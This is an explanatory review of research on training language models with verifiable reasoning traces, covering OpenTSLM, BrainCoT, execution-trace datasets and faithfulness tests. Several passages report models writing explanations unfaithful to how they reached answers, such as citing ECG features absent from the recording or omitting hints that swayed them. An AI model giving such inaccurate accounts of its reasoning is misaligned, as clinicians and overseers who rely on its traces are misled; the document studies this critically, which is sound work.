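# Training language models on checkable reasoning: effects on accuracy, cited evidence and transfer to unseen tasks

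## What checkable reasoning is and why it might make explanations reliable

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Training on checkable reasoning means teaching a model to write traces whose factual statements a program can verify, such as what the heart rate is in a recording or what value a variable holds at a given line of code. Researchers hope this training will make answers more accurate and give people explanations they can rely on.

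Two training methods come up throughout the subject. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that already writes fluent text learns to reproduce given target texts token by token. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the target. If $X$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the target (trace first, then answer), training minimises

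$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X).$$

The formula has no term for truth, so training makes the model more likely to produce the sentences in the target whether they are true or false.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own outputs, without target text. An automatic check scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The check usually covers only the final answer, so a flawed reasoning trace that ends in the right answer gets full reward.

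### Explanations written with the answer in hand

Few datasets contain traces for supervised fine-tuning. A common remedy is to give a stronger "teacher" model the correct answers and have it write a rationale, or justification, for each one. *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) begins its history of rationales with Camburu and colleagues, who collected human explanations for known labels in 2018. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write rationales from the correct answers and then trained the same model on those rationales.

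The rationales used to train OpenTSLM, a family of models that take in medical and wearable-sensor signals alongside text, read as if the model that wrote them had worked out the answer, but its prompt had supplied it. Langer, Kaar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenTSLM*, plotted each recording, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the plot and the correct label, and had it write a rationale leading to that label. For activity recognition, the plot showed 2.56 seconds of accelerometer data, and the prompt offered two activities, the right one and a dissimilar one. The prompt told GPT-4o to "analyze as if you do not yet know which class is correct", but it also gave the answer that the response had to end with. The prompts for sleep stages and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) also forbade any admission of uncertainty.

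GPT-4o mostly could not find the answers from the plots without the label. Its F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) was 10.83 out of 100 on activities and 4.82 on sleep stages. Langer and colleagues list this among their limitations and expect that curated data would give better rationales. A poor classifier can still describe parts of a plot correctly, so the low scores do not prove the rationales false, but they do remove the main reason to assume the rationales are true. Langer and colleagues also read a subset by hand to see whether the rationales were "consistent and sensible", which is closer to a test of plausibility than to a measurement.

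Choosing a dissimilar alternative also creates a subtler problem. The alternative to walking was always sitting, lying, standing, biking or running, so a rationale for walking never had to include what distinguishes it from walking upstairs, although the dataset has classes for both.

Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of the trained model's ECG rationales, with at least two reviewing each one. The model's interpretation was correct or partly correct in 92.9% of cases, and 65.5% of the assessments of whether it had identified the relevant ECG features were positive. The second figure is respectable for a small model but too low for a reader to take each stated feature on trust.

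When a model cites plausible evidence that is not in the input, the error can be hard to spot. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack from a plotted ECG and cited "deep QS complexes". This wave shape is associated with heart attacks, but it was not in the recording. Claude had not been given the label. Xu and colleagues infer that it reached the diagnosis first and justified it afterwards. Its text also gave the diagnosis before the evidence, which fits that reading.

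A teacher model that is given the label has the answer before it writes the explanation. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many ECG datasets, a language model wrote the training explanations from the diagnosis and a machine-generated report, typically without the ECG signal. Oh and colleagues argue that models trained on such text learn to recite the textbook description of a diagnosis regardless of the signal. The usual evaluation does not catch this, because another language model compares the output with a reference explanation produced the same way.

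### Measuring first and writing afterwards

The alternative is to take the measurements before writing anything. A computed feature is a quantity that a fixed procedure derives from the input, so anyone can recompute it. A checkable trace is a reasoning trace whose statements a program can check against computed features, program states or a known solution.

Oh and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for testing models. It locates the waves in an ECG and measures the intervals between them, including the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. If that interval exceeds 200 milliseconds in most beats, the pipeline records the finding "prolonged PR interval". A program can produce training data in a similar way, by writing such findings into sentences, as Gui, Chen and colleagues (2026) did for brain recordings in *BrainCoT*, or by logging the values of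 variables as code runs.

For *Peak-Detector*, a model that finds peaks in physiological signals, a teacher model wrote the explanations and a rule-based program checked all of them for factual consistency with the signal. A review of 250 explanations in *Peak-Detector* (2026) found none that contradicted the signal's shape. The teacher's prompt included the signal's measured attributes, which suggests that the lack of measurements is a bigger problem than the use of a teacher.

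Computed statements can still be wrong. Oh and colleagues' pipeline uses a neural network to find waves, and about 6% of the P waves it reported on a reference database were not there. Xu and colleagues, who check traces with generated code, had physicians review cases in which the code rejected a cardiologist's note. The wave-finding tool was at fault in 63% of these cases and the note in 17%. A computed statement is therefore "true" according to a stated procedure. The advantage over a teacher's prose is that anyone can rerun the procedure and find the mistake.

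### Four properties that can come apart

"Reliable explanation" covers several properties. Evidence accuracy is the share of evidence statements in a model's reasoning trace that are true of the input. Trace validity is whether the steps form a correct derivation under the rules of the task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) requires each step to be locally correct and all the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Causal dependence is how much changing the trace changes the model's answer. Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

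An invented example shows how each can fail on its own. A ten-second heart recording contains 20 beats, and the question is whether the heart rate is fast, meaning above 100 beats a minute. A sound trace would be: "There are 20 beats in ten seconds, which is 120 a minute. That is above 100, so the rate is fast."

| What fails | What the model writes | Why the rest holds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence accuracy | "Counting gives 22 beats, so 132 a minute. 132 is above 100. Fast." | The steps follow from the miscount, the model really used it, and changing 22 to 11 changes the answer. |
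| Trace validity | "Counting gives 20 beats, so 120 a minute. 120 is below 100. Not fast." | The count is true, and the wrong comparison is what produced the answer. Correcting it changes the answer. |
| Causal dependence | The sound trace | The model went through these same steps internally before it wrote them down. The account is accurate, but changing 20 to 11 in the text leaves "fast" in place. |
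| Faithfulness | The sound trace | The model copied "120" from a label in the file and worked back to 20 beats. The statements are true, the steps are valid, and changing the count changes the answer. But no counting took place. |

The answer is right in every row except the one with the faulty comparison, so a test that checks only answers would miss most of these failures. Missing them matters because, for example, a model that copies a file's label will report a count that doesn't match the recording if the label is wrong.

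Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, examined TimeOmni-1, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces and then trained by reinforcement learning with task rewards. On one of its own test tasks, which asks what scenario a series comes from, it answered 88.5% of questions correctly, compared with 41.0% for the model it was built on. Chen and colleagues then used a language model to judge its rationales on a broader benchmark. The data supported 49.4% of the claims about the series. Only 2.1% of rationales passed a strict test of whether their stated premises were grounded in the data, and 27.3% passed a test of whether the key steps followed. The 2.1% pass rate is compatible with about half of the claims being supported, because if a rationale makes five claims and each independently has an even chance of being true, all five are true about 3% of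 the time.

One rationale in the audit correctly gave two amplitudes, 14 and 7.29, but concluded that the second was larger. TimeOmni-1's published training objectives emphasise task outcomes rather than checking intermediate numbers, so these results are not evidence against computed traces. They do show that a model's answer accuracy can more than double while its explanations remain mostly unsound.

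Causal dependence and faithfulness are the easiest pair to confuse. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. This test is useful but partial, since the table includes a faithful trace that fails it and an unfaithful trace that passes.

Different tests of faithfulness also disagree on real models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava planted hints in questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. At least 80% of the reasoning traces never mentioned the hint, which a widely used test counts as unfaithful. But when they replaced these traces with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so the text had affected those answers. They conclude that many such traces are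 incomplete rather than unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues conclude from the dispute that faithfulness should be measured and improved, and that its absence in some traces is no reason to stop reading traces.

### The argument in five premises

The case for checkable traces as a route to reliable explanations needs all of the following:

1. The training traces are true.
2. The trained model's own statements are therefore true on new inputs.
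3. Those statements form a valid derivation.
4. The answer depends on them.
5. All this holds on unseen tasks.

Computing the evidence makes premise 1 true, except where the procedure makes errors. The "therefore" in premise 2 is the first risky step in the argument, though there is good reason to hope it holds. If the target text gives 120 beats a minute for one recording and 72 for another, a model can reliably predict both numbers only by extracting the rate from the signal. Training on true statements thus pushes the model towards measurement, while training on a teacher's stock phrases does not, since the same phrase may accompany every recording with the same label.

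But a model can guess the class from some other cue and then write the feature values that are usual for that class, and many of them will be true. Gui and colleagues use computed features only to build the training data, so on a new recording the trained model receives just the signal and the instruction. *Lapras* (2026) points out that models trained on reference traces may still overlook or misdescribe what is in a new signal, because they have to compress continuous measurements into words. Later steps build on that early description, so an error in it can lead to a wrong answer with a plausible explanation. To avoid this, *Lapras* lets the model reason in continuous vectors and write text only for the answer. The vectors can be decoded into words afterwards if needed.

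True statements do not guarantee premise 3 either. Xu and colleagues separate perception (whether the stated feature is in the signal) from deduction (whether medical knowledge supports the conclusion). They show an OpenTSLM output that correctly reported inverted T-waves but failed at deduction, missing the diagnosis the T-waves pointed to, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber.

Premise 4 needs its own evidence because, under the training formula, the model has both the trace and the original input $X$ available when it predicts the answer, so it can take the answer from $X$ and ignore the trace. Langer and colleagues concede a related point about OpenTSLM: generating a rationale first does not ensure that the model favours the correct label. As for premise 5, a model that has learned to cite beat counts for one question may have nothing relevant to cite for another.

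Premise 1 is not enough for a person overseeing a model, because that person never reads the training traces. A clinician has one new recording, one trace and one answer, and wants to know whether the findings stated in the trace are in the recording and whether the answer is based on them. Developers who read traces for signs of misbehaviour are in the same position. The easiest check is whether the explanation agrees with the answer, but this gives little protection against explanations that aren't grounded in the data. Chen and colleagues found that 92.2% of rationales from TimeOmni-VL, a sister model of TimeOmni-1 that works from images of the time series, agreed with the answer, while only 11.2% passed the strict test of grounding in the data.

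## Reasoning built from measured signal features: the brain-signal model BrainCoT

BrainCoT is a model that answers questions about recordings of brain activity, such as which stage of sleep a person is in or whether they have Alzheimer's disease. Gui and colleagues built it using training traces that a program wrote from measurements of each recording. The traces are therefore almost guaranteed to be true, which makes BrainCoT a good case for studying how much true traces affect what a model learns.

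The recordings are electroencephalograms (EEGs), which measure voltages at electrodes on the scalp, and intracranial EEGs, which use electrodes inside the skull. Gui and colleagues gathered 18 labelled datasets, with about 71,000 hours of recordings from 11,769 people, and cut them into 18.6 million short segments. About two thirds of the hours come from one large sleep study. BrainCoT is small, with 329 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An encoder turns roughly every half second of signal into a vector, and the rest of the network generates text from these vectors and the question.

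Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to answer with only the label, such as "Rapid Eye Movement". In the second, it trains on the same data again, but the target text is a short reasoning trace followed by the same label.

### From a recording to four statements

The program first computes twelve measures on each channel, meaning the signal from one electrode or pair of electrodes. Seven of them describe which frequencies carry the signal's power. Five of those seven are the relative power in the delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma bands, which run from slow waves to fast ones. If $P(f)$ is the power at frequency $f$, the relative power of the band from $a$ to $b$ hertz is

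$$\frac{\int_a^b P(f)\,df}{\int_{0.5}^{45} P(f)\,df},$$

so a relative alpha power of 0.3 means that 30% of the power between 0.5 and 45 hertz lies in the alpha band. The other two are spectral entropy, which is highest when all frequencies carry equal power, and the slope at which power falls off as frequency rises.

The remaining five measures come from the waveform. Line length is the average jump between neighbouring samples, and the zero-crossing rate is how often the signal changes sign. Kurtosis is high when the signal has rare extreme values. Hjorth mobility compares the size of the sample-to-sample changes with the size of the signal, and Hjorth complexity grows as the waveform departs from a pure sine wave.

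Recordings differ in their number of channels, so the program summarises each of the 12 measures across channels by its mean, median, standard deviation and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half). These four statistics give 12 × 4 = 48 features for every segment.

A trace mentions only four of the 48. To choose them, Gui and colleagues estimate each feature's mutual information with the label, separately for each dataset. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $MI_j$ is the score of feature $j$, the chance of drawing that feature first is

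$$p_j = \frac{e^{\alpha MI_j}}{\sum_m e^{\alpha MI_m}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the draw favours informative features. Suppose, with invented values, that there are only three features, with mutual information of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and that $\alpha$ is 10. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.6, so the first-draw probabilities are about 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. In the real procedure, the program keeps drawing until it has four different features. With $\alpha = 1$ the same three features would have probabilities of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, which is close to picking at random. Gui and colleagues do not give the value they used, so it is hard to know how selective the real draw was.

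BrainCoT's program draws features for a segment without using that segment's label. It picks features that are informative across the whole dataset, and the ones it draws for a given segment may well point to the wrong class. In contrast, GPT-4o knew the answer when it wrote the training rationales for OpenTSLM and could pick whatever supported it.

Next, the program converts each chosen value into a level. It finds the four thresholds that divide the dataset's training values into fifths, and it names the fifths low, relatively low, moderate, relatively high and high. Then it puts the four findings into one of four sentence templates. An invented trace for a segment of deep sleep might read: "The signal shows that mean relative delta power is high; additionally, mean spectral entropy is low, median zero-crossing rate is low, and mean line length is relatively low." The answer, "Non-REM Stage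 3", comes straight after it. (The developers of *fMRI-LM*, a model for functional MRI brain scans, also generated training text from computed features, though as descriptions of the scan.)

Such a trace lists the four findings and concludes that they indicate deep sleep, with no steps in between, so there is no derivation to check. BrainCoT therefore can't show much about whether true traces teach valid reasoning, whatever it shows about evidence.

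Truth by construction has an exception when recordings have only one channel. The standard deviation and interquartile range across channels are then always zero. In a dataset made up of such recordings, all four thresholds are zero too. The published rule assigns the top level to any value at or above the fourth threshold, so, taken literally, it describes the spread as "high" when there is none. These features carry no information about the label, so the draw should rarely pick them if $\alpha$ is large. Three of the twelve test datasets have a single channel, but the problem would matter in the training datasets, and Gui and colleagues do not list channel counts for those.

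### Weighting the trace by the answer

A trace is much longer than an answer. If training simply added up the loss over all tokens, most of the pressure would go into imitating traces. A model that has learned the templates but guesses the four levels at random has a loss of $4 \ln 5 \approx 6.4$ on the levels alone, whereas a coin-flip guess at a two-way answer costs only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Gui and colleagues were concerned that the model would learn to produce text that looks like a trace but has little connection to the answer. Their training loss is

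$$L = L_{ans} + w\,L_{think}, \qquad w = e^{-L_{ans}/\tau},$$

where $L_{ans}$ is the loss on the answer tokens, $L_{think}$ is the loss on the trace tokens, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight $w$ falls as the answer gets worse. At $\tau = 1$ (an invented value, since the paper gives none), an answer loss of 0.1 produces a weight of about 0.90, and an answer loss of 2.3 produces a weight of about 0.10. For a single segment at $\tau = 1$, the weight is just the probability that the model currently gives to the correct answer. So the trace counts almost fully where the model already gets the answer right and very little where it gets it wrong.

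Training treats $w$ as a constant when computing each update. Otherwise the model could sometimes reduce its total loss by getting answers wrong, because that would shrink the penalty on the trace.

Gui and colleagues intend this weighting to focus learning on evidence that helps the model reach correct answers. However, the formula does not compare the answer loss with the loss without the trace, so it can favor traces that accompany correct answers without causing them. A segment whose class is obvious from the signal gets a high weight even if the trace contributes nothing. A hard segment gets a low weight, even though a measured finding might have changed the answer there.

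The weighting does seem to help. Gui and colleagues tested three versions of BrainCoT with one component changed in each, and accuracy fell furthest in the version without the weighting. It also fell when they chose the four features at random instead of by mutual information. (The text gives the order of the drops but not their sizes.)

The random-feature result is more informative because traces built from randomly chosen features are just as true as the originals. If accuracy still falls, the truth of the training statements isn't enough, and their relevance to the label matters too. Gui and colleagues did not run the opposite experiment, which would measure how much truth contributes by keeping the relevant feature names but shuffling the levels between segments, making most of the statements false. BrainCoT therefore doesn't directly test whether computed traces work better than a teacher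 model's plausible prose.

### What the second stage added

Gui and colleagues tested BrainCoT on 12 datasets that it had not trained on. The model gets a recording and a multiple-choice question, and its answer is the option letter with the highest probability. Random guessing would average about 43%, since nine of the datasets have two classes, one has four and two have five. The table gives accuracy in percent. For "scrambled trace", they randomly replaced the feature names and levels in the trace before the model answered.

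| Test data | Stage one, no trace | Stage two, no trace | Stage two, with trace | Stage two, scrambled trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 12 | 57.59 | 62.91 | 67.41 | 60.71 |
| ISRUC (sleep stages) | 83.30 | 81.80 | 82.77 | 75.63 |
| Dreams (sleep stages) | 73.27 | 75.77 | 77.66 | 67.83 |
| APAVA (Alzheimer's) | 45.12 | 63.78 | 73.20 | 65.64 |
| ADFSU (Alzheimer's) | 57.58 | 71.10 | 80.05 | 77.11 |
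| ADHD | 47.95 | 47.72 | 59.13 | 50.92 |
| Schizo (schizophrenia) | 47.07 | 56.70 | 62.23 | 59.80 |
| SEE (epilepsy) | 61.56 | 61.50 | 61.45 | 49.85 |

Average accuracy rises by 9.82 percentage points from stage one to the full model. The stage-two model achieves 5.32 of those points (54%) when it answers without writing a reasoning trace. The other 4.50 points appear when the model writes a trace first.

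Gui and colleagues take the 5.32 points as a sign that training on traces improved the model's understanding of the tasks. They may well be right, since the network has to represent delta power to predict its level, and that representation may also help it answer directly. In that case, the benefit comes from using the features as extra training targets. A model might get the same benefit by learning to write the measurements after the answer, where they could not serve as reasoning.

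Stage two also trains the model on the correct answers a second time, at a tenth of the original peak learning rate, and this might have improved the model even without the traces. To rule this out, the paper would need a control that runs stage two on answers alone, with the same data and number of steps, but it doesn't include one.

Results on the individual datasets give some support to the less interesting explanation. About half of the no-trace gain comes from the two Alzheimer's datasets. On APAVA, which has only 23 participants, the stage-one model had an AUC of 35.43. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. A score of 50 is guessing, so 35 means the model tended to rank healthy people above patients. Many kinds of further training might fix such an error.

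In ADFSU, 80 of the 92 participants have Alzheimer's, so answering "Alzheimer's disease" every time would be about 87% accurate, better than BrainCoT's 80.05%. The model's AUC of 71.79 on this dataset is a fairer summary. Across all 12 datasets, the average AUC was 63.18 after stage one, 69.56 after stage two without a reasoning trace, and 74.33 after stage two with one. Stage two and the trace contribute to this gain in about the same proportions as they do for accuracy.

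The second stage did not improve accuracy on ISRUC, a dataset of overnight recordings from 100 people. Accuracy was 83.30% before and 82.77% after, a difference smaller than the variation between test folds. Sleep staging was also the task BrainCoT had been trained on most. That training doesn't rule out a gain, since accuracy on Dreams, the other sleep dataset, rose by about four points, but the large improvements came on datasets where the stage-one model was near chance.

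### A model from the same laboratory without traces

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with BrainCoT's, trained a model called METIS to answer the same kinds of question without reasoning traces (*A Language-Guided Multimodal Foundation Model...*). METIS is the closest thing to the missing control, and its 20 training datasets include 17 of BrainCoT's 18.

METIS was tested on 17 datasets, including all 12 of BrainCoT's, and its developers report its AUC without further training for eight of those 12. METIS averages 79.7 on these eight, compared with 68.3 for BrainCoT after stage one and 77.5 for the full BrainCoT with traces. METIS does much better on ADHD (72.4 against 59.4), while BrainCoT does much better on NMT, a dataset of normal and abnormal EEGs (75.1 against 66.2).

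The comparison is not controlled, because METIS converts the signal into spectrograms before processing it, was trained on three datasets that BrainCoT was not, and differs in other training settings. Still, it shows that a model trained only on answers, with mostly the same data, can reach BrainCoT's level. It also suggests that BrainCoT's stage one was a weak starting point. If so, part of the improvement from stage two may have only made up for that weakness.

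Gui and colleagues mention METIS but do not use it as a baseline. They compare BrainCoT, which used no labels from the test datasets, with seven other brain-signal models. None of the seven could run under that condition, so each was given a small share of the labels from each test dataset. BrainCoT's 67.41% beats the best of them by 3.85 points when they get 1% of the labels. When they get 10%, the best one reaches 67.69%. These are good results for BrainCoT, but they provide little evidence about the effect of traces, because BrainCoT had learned from millions of labelled recordings and most of the other models had learned from unlabelled ones. The comparison also depends on which models were chosen, since no model led in every setting in *Brain4FMs* (2026), a benchmark of 17 such models on 21 datasets.

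### What scrambling the trace shows

With a scrambled reasoning trace, average accuracy falls from 67.41% to 60.71%, which is lower than with no trace. This is the paper's best evidence that the model uses what it writes, because scrambling the trace would not affect accuracy if the answer came entirely from the recording.

The effect of scrambling the trace varies a lot between datasets. It caused a drop of almost 12 points on SEE, where writing a trace gave no benefit, and seven points on ISRUC. So the model can be sensitive to a trace that wasn't improving its accuracy, and a large drop after scrambling doesn't show how much the trace had helped.

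Accuracy was higher with a scrambled trace than with no trace on seven of the 12 datasets, including ADFSU (77.11% against 71.10%). One possible reason is that stage two taught the model to answer after a trace, so answering without one is an unfamiliar format. If so, some of the 4.50-point benefit of writing a trace would come from the familiar format rather than the evidence. The AUC results weaken this explanation, because by that measure the scrambled trace beats no trace on only two datasets, ADHD and APAVA, and the two are level at about 70 on ADFSU. It seems that having a trace mostly changes how readily the model picks one option over the other, while the trace's content improves how well the model separates patients from healthy people.

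A correct answer can depend on the trace even if the model didn't measure the trace's levels from the signal. The model might guess the class first and then fill in that class's usual levels, in which case scrambling them would still ruin the answer. A more informative test would change one level at a time and check whether the answer changes as the training data predict, for example away from deep sleep when delta power goes from "high" to "low". Gui and colleagues report only the overall drop in accuracy, which a confusing or self-contradictory trace could also cause.

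### Whether BrainCoT's own statements are true

Gui and colleagues describe BrainCoT's traces as verifiable, and they are, at least once someone has fixed the thresholds. But on a new recording the model has to estimate the features itself, and the researchers never score its statements against the signal. This is surprising, because the check would take little work. Every trace names four features, and they already have the program that computes all 48.

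Gui and colleagues offer a handful of examples. In one, the model without a trace misclassifies a segment as Non-REM Stage 2. When it generates a trace, which lists lower gamma power and higher beta power, it correctly classifies the segment as REM sleep. Gui and colleagues point out that raised beta activity is a cue experts use in sleep staging. That makes the example plausible, but they chose it from cases in which the trace corrected an error, and such cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

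The BrainCoT paper also tested whether the 48 computed features contain enough information to be useful, by training six standard classifiers on them with labels from the test datasets. The best classifier, XGBoost, reached an average AUC of 79.57, against 74.33 for BrainCoT. The comparison is unfair to BrainCoT, which had no labels from those datasets, but it shows that the features can support good predictions without the raw signal.

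BrainCoT trails the best classifier by the most on the datasets where it scores lowest. It scored 59.44 on ADHD, against 80.31 for the best classifier, and 64.24 on SEE, against 81.89. Either BrainCoT writes the wrong levels for these recordings, or it writes the right ones and draws the wrong conclusion from them. Four coarse levels also hold less information than 48 exact values, but that limits BrainCoT on every dataset, and on ISRUC it beat all six classifiers. Scoring the statements would show whether the levels or the conclusions are wrong. Wrong levels would call for better measurement, and wrong conclusions for better knowledge of what the measurements mean.

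A fair score would need a baseline. Each level covers a fifth of the training values, so random guessing gets about 20% of levels right. A model that recognises the class and writes its typical levels would do much better. If, hypothetically, 70% of deep-sleep segments had "high" delta power, a model could write "high" for all of them and be right 70% of the time without measuring anything.

### "High" compared with what

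Before anyone can score the statements, they have to decide what "high" means. In training, it means the top fifth of the dataset that the segment came from, so the 18 datasets have 18 different scales. Delta power is usually much greater in deep sleep than in a waking adult. Suppose the threshold for "high" relative delta power is 0.80 in a dataset of overnight recordings and 0.45 in a dataset of people sitting awake. A value of 0.60 might then be "moderate" in the first and would be "high" in the second. Both statements are true of the same number. (The thresholds are invented.)

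BrainCoT receives one segment at a time and no thresholds, so on a new dataset it can at best implicitly apply the thresholds of whichever training data the segment and question most resemble. Someone checking the trace could use the same thresholds, if they could work out which ones they were. They could also compute new thresholds from the new dataset, which requires a whole collection of recordings, or from all the training data pooled together. These choices can lead to different verdicts on the same sentence in the trace.

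The meaning of these labels also depends on who is in the dataset. If most participants are patients whose brain waves have slowed, a "moderate" amount of slow activity is moderate for a patient but may be abnormal for anyone else. A doctor with a single recording would probably take "high" to mean high for a healthy person of that age, but BrainCoT was not trained to make that comparison.

Gui and colleagues have sensible reasons for using levels. Absolute values vary between people, hospitals and devices, and experts talk in these terms. But while the program can recompute every training statement exactly, a statement about a new recording can't be judged true or false until someone names the comparison group. Printing the measured value and the thresholds next to the level would solve most of this, because the model would have to produce a number and anyone could check how far off it was.

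### What "zero-shot" means for BrainCoT

Gui and colleagues call the results on the 12 test datasets zero-shot, meaning that the model was not trained on those datasets and had no access to their labels. They state that the tasks themselves may occur in pretraining, and most do. The training data include two datasets for sleep staging, three with Alzheimer's patients and several for epilepsy, and the labels also cover Parkinson's disease and ADHD. The test questions use the same wordings as in training. One test dataset, Mayo, comes from the same publication as one of the training datasets, though it has different patients from a different hospital.

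The results mostly concern familiar questions about recordings from unseen datasets. This is still a real test, because equipment, electrode positions and patients all change between datasets, and a model can easily learn the quirks of one hospital.

Schizophrenia is the exception, because it is not among the listed pretraining labels. The test dataset has 84 participants, 45 of them patients. BrainCoT's AUC was 52.86 after stage one, close to guessing. After stage two, it was 62.51 without a reasoning trace and 73.53 with one. Scrambling the trace lowered it to 62.48. These results are consistent with measured evidence helping on a new task, and the gain from writing the trace is among the largest on any dataset.

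However, the question offers only two options, "Normal" and "Schizophrenia", and the training data contain many healthy people. A model that has learned what normal recordings look like can do well by labeling any unusual recording "Schizophrenia", even if it has learned nothing specific to the disorder. A test that included patients with another disorder would show whether the model can distinguish the two disorders. METIS reached 72.1 on the same dataset without writing any reasoning, and with so few participants, the 1.4-point difference between the models is well within the variation between test folds.

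## Reasoning built from program execution

Each value in a running program follows from earlier values by a fixed rule, so the values form a chain of steps, which BrainCoT's measurements do not. Several research groups have turned records of program runs into training text, hoping that a model that learns to follow a program line by line will also reason better about mathematics and logic.

### From a log to sentences

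A tracing tool records each line as it runs, along with any variable that changes. Take a program of five lines:

```
1  total = 0
2  for n in [3, 2, 5]:
3      if n > total:
4          total = total + n
5  print(total)
```

It goes through the numbers 3, 2 and 5, and adds a number to the total only if that number is larger than the total so far. A simplified record of the run looks like this:

```
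line 1   total = 0
line 2   n = 3
line 3
line 4   total = 3
line 2   n = 2
line 3
line 2   n = 5
line 3
line 4   total = 8
line 5   prints 8
```

Line 4 does not appear after n = 2, so the test on line 3 must have failed for that number. A verbal version might read: "The total starts at 0. The first number, 3, is greater than 0, so the total becomes 3. The next number, 2, is not greater than 3, so the total stays at 3. The last number, 5, is greater than 3, so the total becomes 8. The program prints 8."

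Suppose a language model translates the log and writes that the total "drops to 2" at the second number, but still gives 8 as the final answer. A checker can extract the totals from the text (0, 3, 2, 8) and reject it because the log has only 0, 3 and 8. A check of the final answer alone would accept the text. Neither check would catch "the total stays at 3 because 2 is even", which gives the right value for the wrong reason.

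### What each pipeline checks

*NEXT* (2024), an earlier method for repairing buggy programs, gave the model a program and its execution record, so that the model's written reasoning could draw on actual values from the run. The later pipelines use these records to produce training text in bulk.

Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, ran Python programs for science problems, puzzles and similar tasks, and logged each run with a tracing tool called Snoop. They dropped programs that used random numbers, took more than five seconds or produced more than 300 lines of log. They then had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, restate each log as step-by-step thinking with the exact values. Their prompt included the instruction "Pretend you are not given the execution trace". OpenTSLM's rationales were written from a similar prompt, but here the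 writing model had a true record of every step.

This produced about 15,000 training examples. The pipeline never compares the finished text with the log, so the text's accuracy depends on Qwen3-32B. Jung and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check the intermediate steps of 200 samples, and it found no errors in 91.5% of them. The figure was 73.0% for CodeI/O, an earlier method in which the same writing model was given the program and its input but had to infer the execution steps. (The text presents this as a test of the training data, but the results caption mentions LiveBench, a test benchmark.) Having the log thus cut the share of faulty explanations by about two thirds, from 27.0% to 8.5%, at least as judged by another language model.

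Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the execution log as a check instead. Their dataset, TracePile, has 2.6 million explanations totaling about 19 billion tokens. To produce them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is given a question and a program and traces the run itself, up to five times per problem. On algorithmic tasks, it also has to list the successive states of the variables in a fixed format. A checking program compares this list and the final output with the true log and discards any explanation that doesn't match.

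The check covers the list but not the sentences around it, and it doesn't apply to every explanation. For mathematical problems, which make up 45% of TracePile, it compares only the final result. The published example from a programming competition also reports only the output.

The four examples in the paper's appendix give an idea of what gets through:

- In one, the model traces a search through a small graph and lists every state of an array. All the values are correct.
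- The competition example describes a step that appends a newline character, but the program has no such step.
- A third example narrates a loop over `range(n_left)` where `n_left` is "Bob Smith". Python's `range` needs a whole number, so the real program would have stopped with an error.
- The fourth, a sum of prime numbers, describes a test of whether 10 is divisible by 2 and 3. The program stops after 2.

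Four examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistakes are the kind that a check of listed values or final answers would probably miss.

In *Generating Verifiable Chain of Thoughts from Exection-Traces*, Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025) record what a program does and narrate the record in natural language, as Jung and colleagues do. The paper's data cover both predicting a program's output from its input and working back from an output to an input that would produce it. Thakur and colleagues call the resulting rationales "verifiable by design" and argue that the method eliminates logical hallucinations at the source.

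The first description is fair, since anyone can rerun the program and compare. The second is too strong, because although the log fixes the values, the model writing the narration still has to choose which ones to mention and explain how they are connected. Jung and colleagues' audit suggests that a capable model can get this wrong even with the log in its prompt.

### Accuracy on code and on everything else

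Jung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table groups their seven benchmarks into "coding" (one part of LiveBench), "mathematics" (the average of two benchmarks) and "other" (the average of four, covering logic puzzles, exam questions and graduate-level science). All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Coding, 4B | Mathematics, 4B | Other, 4B | Coding, 8B | Mathematics, 8B | Other, 8B |
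|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 73.0 | 51.9 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 52.3 |
| Raw logs | 8.3 | 44.0 | 39.7 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 38.1 |
| CodeI/O explanations | 39.3 | 74.7 | 52.5 | 37.1 | 74.9 | 54.6 |
| Translated logs | 44.5 | 73.7 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 76.0 | 55.1 |

Training on the raw logs hurt performance the most, even though they are the most accurate text in this comparison, so accuracy alone does not make text good for training. The 4B model's score on LiveBench's mathematics questions fell from 59.5% to 3.1%. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to the logs' format, which is very different from the way the model normally reasons.

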